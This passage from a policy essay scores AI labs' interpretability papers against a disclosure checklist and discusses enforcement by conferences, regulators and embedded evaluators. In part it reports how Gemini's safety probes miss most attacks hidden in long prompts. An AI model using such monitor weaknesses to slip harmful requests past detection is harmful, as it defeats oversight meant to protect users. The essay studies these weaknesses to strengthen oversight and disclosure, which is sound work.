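The multi-turn test has a similar mismatch, but it can be explained. The appendix lists 320 conversations, while the error rates fit 259 attacks. The false-alarm rates fit 61 harmless conversations, which account for the rest of the 320. For the short attacks, the appendix lists 918 prompts but the error rates fit 431, and no similar explanation is obvious.

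The paper reports other counts clearly. It compares 13 probes, each trained with 100 random seeds. The team also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best versions are kept. The paper reports two of these designs. It also discloses that AlphaEvolve's feedback included some long prompts, a type of data that the main experiments reserve for testing. Item 3 gets 1 because some test-set sizes don't agree with the results.

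The paper scores 2 on item 4. Its main "example" is the selected probe, and the team explains why it chose that probe and reports the other probes' results alongside. The team rejected a version with a slightly lower total error because its results were much less certain.

### Error bars and a weak baseline

The paper gives 95% intervals and explains them at length, which earns full marks on item 10. But the intervals for probes and language models measure different things. A probe's interval shows how the result might change if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while the interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how it might change with a different sample of test prompts. A probe's result would also vary with the test prompts, so its interval is too narrow for a fair comparison with Flash.

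The simple linear probe may also be too weak a baseline. On public datasets, the team's own linear probe had a median score of 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5, while an ordinary statistical method from earlier research scored 0.94. The team attributes the gap to training settings designed for larger probes, and uses the earlier result as its baseline on those datasets. If the linear probes for Gemini had the same problem, the new designs have a smaller advantage than the table suggests. Poor training can't explain the 99% miss rate on long attacks, though, because averaging would dilute the signal from a short request however well the team trained the probe.

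### What Google keeps back

The paper says that the team didn't release the prompts it used to generate attacks, and that Google hasn't released the version of Gemini without safety training that the team used as a yardstick for harmful answers. It gives no reasons and names no outsider who has seen either, so it scores 1 on item 12. Google probably didn't want to publish a tool for writing successful attacks, but a one-sentence explanation and an attestation would have earned full marks.

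More importantly, the paper says its findings "informed the successful deployment" of probes in Gemini, but it doesn't say which design Google deployed or how often that probe raises false alarms among real users. The error rates come from a research test, and the deployed system could be better or worse.

### Full marks for work on Gemma

The appendix repeats the probe comparison on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, using public datasets. The paper gets a 2 on item 11 for this and for its pseudocode of the best AlphaEvolve design. A stricter scorer who didn't accept pseudocode as code would give it a 0, because the Gemma results count only if the paper also meets the minimum.

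The Gemma results are weak evidence about Gemini. The public datasets cover subjects such as ethics, news categories and whether a description is short, and none of the prompts contains a cyberattack hidden in a million tokens of code. The top design on Gemma is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. On Gemini, an attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of the long attacks. Someone who relied on the open-model results could have picked one of the worst available probes for Google's purpose. The team says that attention probes may be best when the test data resemble the training data.

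Google DeepMind has also released Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. A paper that used them could publish every prompt, failure and control, so anyone could rerun the study. It might well score 24 out of 24 and deserve it. The research would be valuable, but people outside Google would know no more about Gemini than before.

Averaging all of a company's scores can hide poor disclosure about its closed models. If a company published ten Gemma papers that each scored 24 and one Gemini paper that scored 10, its average would be almost 23. Anyone ranking companies should therefore keep scores for open and closed models separate, and use only the closed-model scores to judge disclosure about a company's main products.

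### What the type of claim does to the scores

Google DeepMind's probe claim scores 13 of 18 possible points. OpenAI's persona claim scores 9 points based on the disclosures found in the search, with five items unresolved. On the six items scored for both papers, Google DeepMind has 9 points and OpenAI has 8, which is not a meaningful difference.

The papers score differently partly because the teams were trying to show different things. A company that builds a detector has to measure how often it is wrong, so a probe paper will usually do well on item 7. A probe paper doesn't have to explain how the model works, so items 5, 6 and 8 don't apply. Google DeepMind's 2023 circuit analysis of Chinchilla, an earlier closed model, did try to explain this, so those items would apply to it even though it comes from the same company.

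Which items apply also depends on how a claim is worded. If OpenAI claimed only that feature 10 helps to tell misaligned models from normal ones, item 8 would no longer apply.

OpenAI could have reported the replacement error and the intervals for its steering effects without revealing much about GPT-4o, so the type of claim doesn't excuse leaving them out. These gaps may reflect the field's habits more than a wish to hide something, since OpenAI was unusually open in the same paper about how it searched for features.

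| Item | OpenAI: toxic persona in GPT-4o | Google DeepMind: probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Main reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim, version, layers | 2 (Section 3.1; Appendix G.3) | 1 (Introduction; Appendix C) | Claim type: a detector paper has little reason to say that it claims only a correlation |
| 2. Planned analyses | – | 1 (Appendix K) | Disclosure |
| 3. Flow count | 2 (Section 3.1; Appendix D.3) | 1 (Section 5.3; Appendix B) | Disclosure: some of Google's counts don't agree |
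| 4. Choice of examples | 1 (Section 3.2; Appendix D.4) | 2 (Section 5.1) | Mostly claim type: a detector's results cover whole test sets |
| 5. Failure rate | – | Doesn't apply | Claim type |
| 6. Replacement error | – | Doesn't apply | Claim type, but OpenAI could have reported it |
| 7. Accuracy of labels or readouts | 1 (Appendix D.5) | 2 (Sections 4 and 5.1) | Mostly claim type |
| 8. Intervention effects | 1 (Section 3.1; Appendix D.3) | Doesn't apply | Claim type |
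| 9. Controls | 1 (Appendix D.8) | 1 (Sections 3 and 5.1) | No difference: neither says that its list is complete |
| 10. Uncertainty | – | 2 (Section 5.1.1; Appendix J) | Disclosure |
| 11. Open-model version or raw examples | 1 (Appendices G.2 and G.7) | 2 (Appendices A and F.2) | Choice of experiments: only Google tried an open model |
| 12. What is withheld | – | 1 (Appendix H) | Disclosure |
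| Points located | 9, with five items open | 13 of 18 | |

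## Who could require the checklist and what happens to withheld details

Medical checklists seem to have worked best when an editor enforced them, so the twelve-item checklist needs an enforcer with similar power. This could be conferences and journals, editors inside the companies, the people who write system cards, funders or regulators.

### Conferences, companies and funders

NeurIPS already rejects papers submitted without its own checklist, so it could add a question about flow counts next year. But a conference rule applies only to papers that companies submit, and Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where conference rules don't apply. Journal rules have the same limit, although a company that wants to publish in *Nature* has to accept its terms.

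A company could also adopt the checklist for papers on its own site. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of short research notes, names an editor for a note by three other researchers. Such an editor could ask for the checklist's twelve answers before posting a full paper. An editor employed by the company isn't independent, but may know which experiments failed and would then notice if the paper left them out.

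The people who write system cards are probably in the best position to require the checklist. They choose which research findings to cite when the company argues that a model is safe to release, and they could refuse to cite any paper that doesn't answer the twelve items. Researchers who want to influence releases would then have a reason to keep track of these details. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers usually write these reports on tight commercial schedules. Developers won't delay a release by a week to find out how many prompts a team discarded, so researchers need to have the answers ready before the system card is written.

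Funders have little influence over Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which can pay for their own research, but more over the organisations that check these companies. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic has discussed pilot projects with nonprofits that would use their own funding. A foundation that funds one of these nonprofits could require it to publish what it saw and what it couldn't see.

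### What the laws cover

The European Union's code of practice, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 require large AI developers to report on safety. Their disclosure rules cover safety testing and risk assessment in general and do not mention interpretability, so they apply to an interpretability result only when a company uses it as evidence about a serious risk.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
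|---|---|---|---|
| What the company reports | All evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | The same summaries, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| Who outside sees unredacted material | The EU's AI Office | Nobody, as a rule | The auditor |
| What the public sees | A summary, if needed to deal with the risks | The summaries, with an explanation of any redactions | The same, plus a redacted audit report |

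The European text is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It lists a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of risk, and says that evaluation teams should have access to a model's activations where appropriate. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, simulations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but none examines a model's internals. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and the definition of an evaluation is broad, so a company that used text readouts to argue that its model hadn't recognised a safety test would probably have to report that work. The Code would not cover a paper on how Claude plans its rhymes.

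Some of the Code's requirements resemble items on the checklist. For each relevant evaluation, a company must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, a version of item 4. If a fifth of a method's readouts were nonsense, five random samples would include none of the nonsense about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%), although the AI Office can ask for more samples. The Code also lists ways to show that a result is valid, including large samples, controls for confounding and figures for how often graders agreed. It doesn't call for a failure rate or replacement error. Its wording, "all results", could cover a flow count, but the company decides which results are relevant.

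The public may see very little of this, because the full report goes to the AI Office and companies can remove sensitive commercial information from the published summary. The Code is also optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission could begin enforcing against them in August 2026.

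The chapter's drafters say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5–15 companies. They also want the AI Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply. A page of guidance on interpretability evidence is probably the easiest legal route for the checklist, because it wouldn't require amending a law.

The two American laws share much of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the current name of SB 315, both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition covers the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, so evidence about hidden deception could form part of a risk assessment.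 But the company has to publish only a summary of the assessment, and a sentence such as "our analysis of the model's internals found no sign of deception" might be enough.

The California and Illinois laws each require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They also forbid materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Neither state can make a company adopt the checklist, but a company could write into its framework that any interpretability evidence in its risk assessments will answer the twelve items. Ignoring the checklist would then break the law in California and, from 2028, in Illinois, where an auditor would also look for it.

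Both laws also require developers to describe and justify their redactions, as far as secrecy allows. This requirement covers most of item 12, but it applies only to text that a company wrote and then removed, so it doesn't cover failed prompts that a team never wrote down.

### Outside evaluators since September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September 2026 essay that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

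Anthropic announced in October that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get roughly the same access as its own employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

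Employees can't share customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture with METR. An interpretability team's flow count doesn't seem to be any of these, so METR could presumably see and publish it. METR might not be able to confirm a model's size.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets the access its assessment needs rather than an employee's access. That criticism seems fair on the published terms, though OpenAI calls this a first phase.

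Goodfire's part is the most relevant to interpretability. It will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's platform to analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training. Few outsiders have had that kind of access to a closed model. Goodfire has an interest in showing that its platform works, so its reports should answer the twelve items too.

None of the published terms for evaluators includes checking the numbers in a company's interpretability papers. This check would be a small addition for a team already working inside the company.

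### Attestation for one number

Suppose a company claims to have found a sabotage feature in its model. It searched for features linked to 50 behaviours, but won't publish that number because it thinks rivals could use it to guess its research plans. Instead, it asks an outside evaluator to attest to the search.

The evaluator needs the log that the team kept during the project, rather than a spreadsheet that the team compiled afterwards. It also needs an independent record to compare with the log, such as the list of jobs run on the company's computers. It could pick 30 search jobs at random from that list and look for each one in the log. If the team had left 10% of its searches out of the log, this check would catch at least one omission 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰).

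The evaluator could then sign a statement like this:

> We read the log of all searches from March to June and found all 30 of the randomly chosen jobs we looked for. The team searched for between 40 and 60 behaviours. We did not judge whether the feature's label is correct. The company paid us for this work and could not change this statement.

For most purposes, a company can report a range for the number of searches it ran. If each search has a 2% chance of a lucky find, the chance of at least one is 55% for 40 searches and 70% for 60. A reader given the range 40 to 60 can therefore tell that a single sabotage feature is weak evidence, without the company revealing the exact number.

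The published range should earn 1 point on item 3. If only the evaluator knows the number, item 3 should score 0 and the attestation should count towards item 12. This is stricter than STREAM, which doesn't deduct points for properly withheld details, but publishing a flow count is rarely dangerous.

An evaluator can check a count in a few days using a log, but checking a steering result is much more demanding because it requires access to the model's internals.

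### How independence can fail

Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic are the obvious problem. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The legal tests are looser or less clear. The EU Code's test is whether an evaluator depends on the company, and a consulting firm as large as Accenture could plausibly say it doesn't. Illinois bars auditors with a "financial interest" in the developer, and lawyers could argue over whether a joint business group counts as one.

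Control over what evaluators publish can do as much damage as money. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Suppose a company asks three such evaluators to check its flow count, and two of them find searches missing from the log. If the company lets only the third publish, readers will see only the clean attestation. Readers can trust an attestation much more if the evaluator announces the job before starting it and can publish whatever it finds.

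Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them, since a team may remember a failed approach that it never logged. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. (The agreement calls this confirmation an "attestation", but here it comes from the company rather than the outsider.) If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a decent compromise, although an unlogged failure is hard to establish independently.

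Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, a researcher who read the story might hesitate to tell an evaluator about 45 unreadable graphs.

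### How the checklist could backfire

Authors can still fill in items with boilerplate such as "We ran appropriate controls (see appendix)". Scorers can score such an answer 0, but most readers will never see the scorers' notes, so whoever requires the checklist should send such answers back to the authors.

Flattering metrics are harder to prevent. Once failure rates are published side by side, a team with a rate of 75% will want a lower one. It could switch to short factual questions or loosen its definition of a readable graph. Both choices are legitimate if the paper discloses them, but the rate would fall without the method improving. Using the same prompts and definition in every paper would help, at least for comparisons within a company.

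Legal rules may also discourage precise answers. A published failure rate is much more likely to turn out to be false than a vague statement such as "the method sometimes fails." The exception for good-faith statements should protect honest mistakes, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer the vague statement.

The worst outcome of requiring the checklist would be fewer informal notes. *Circuits Updates* asks readers to treat its results like thoughts a colleague shares "for a few minutes at a lab meeting", and says some are minor points the team will probably never write up. If each note needed twelve checklist answers, many would never appear, and outsiders would know less than they do now.

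### Three tiers

The remedy is to ask for more as the stakes rise.

| Tier | Examples | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| Informal note | *Circuits Updates*, blog posts about early results | The model, how the authors chose their examples, and the number of attempts if they know it. No score. |
| Research paper | Papers on a company's site, preprints, conference papers | All twelve items |
| Safety claim | System cards, risk reports, reports to regulators | All twelve items, with actual counts for items 3 and 5 and an attestation for anything withheld |

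The June note already comes close to meeting the first tier. It describes an autoencoder trained on activations averaged over a whole message instead of on each token, which leaves far fewer features to read. The note names the model (Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model), the layer and the AI judge. It also reports a result that counts against the new method. The judge picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary features, although it usually preferred the averaged ones as a complete description. The note omits only how the authors chose their main example, in which a model says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it.

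A claim's tier should depend on how the company uses the claim, or companies could call everything informal. The same note says that the team has tried several ways of finding the important features in a transcript, "with varying degrees of success", and gives a method used in the system card for Opus 4.6 as an example. That description is enough for a lab meeting, but readers of a system card would need to know how often the method failed.

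### One to three days of work

Nobody has timed a team filling in the twelve items. The estimate below is for one paper by a team that kept a log.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing twelve short answers, at 20–30 minutes each | 4–6 |
| Taking the counts from the log | 2–8 |
| Calculating intervals and error figures | 2–4 |
| Agreeing inside the company on what to withhold | 2–8 |
| Total | 10–26 |

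These hours are guesses. The first line is based partly on STREAM's short sample answers and its three-page reporting template. The closest measurement is the three-day editorial delay in the *PLOS ONE* trial, which is waiting time rather than time spent working.

The total leaves out new experiments, which the checklist doesn't require. Having a second person judge 60 attribution graphs would add about ten hours, at ten minutes each. An outsider might need two days for an attestation like the one above, assuming 15 minutes to check each of the 30 jobs and another day to write the statement.

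Without a log, the estimate is useless. The team would have to reconstruct months of discarded prompts from old files and memory. If it couldn't, it would have to take a 0 on items 3 and 5 and start a log for the next paper.
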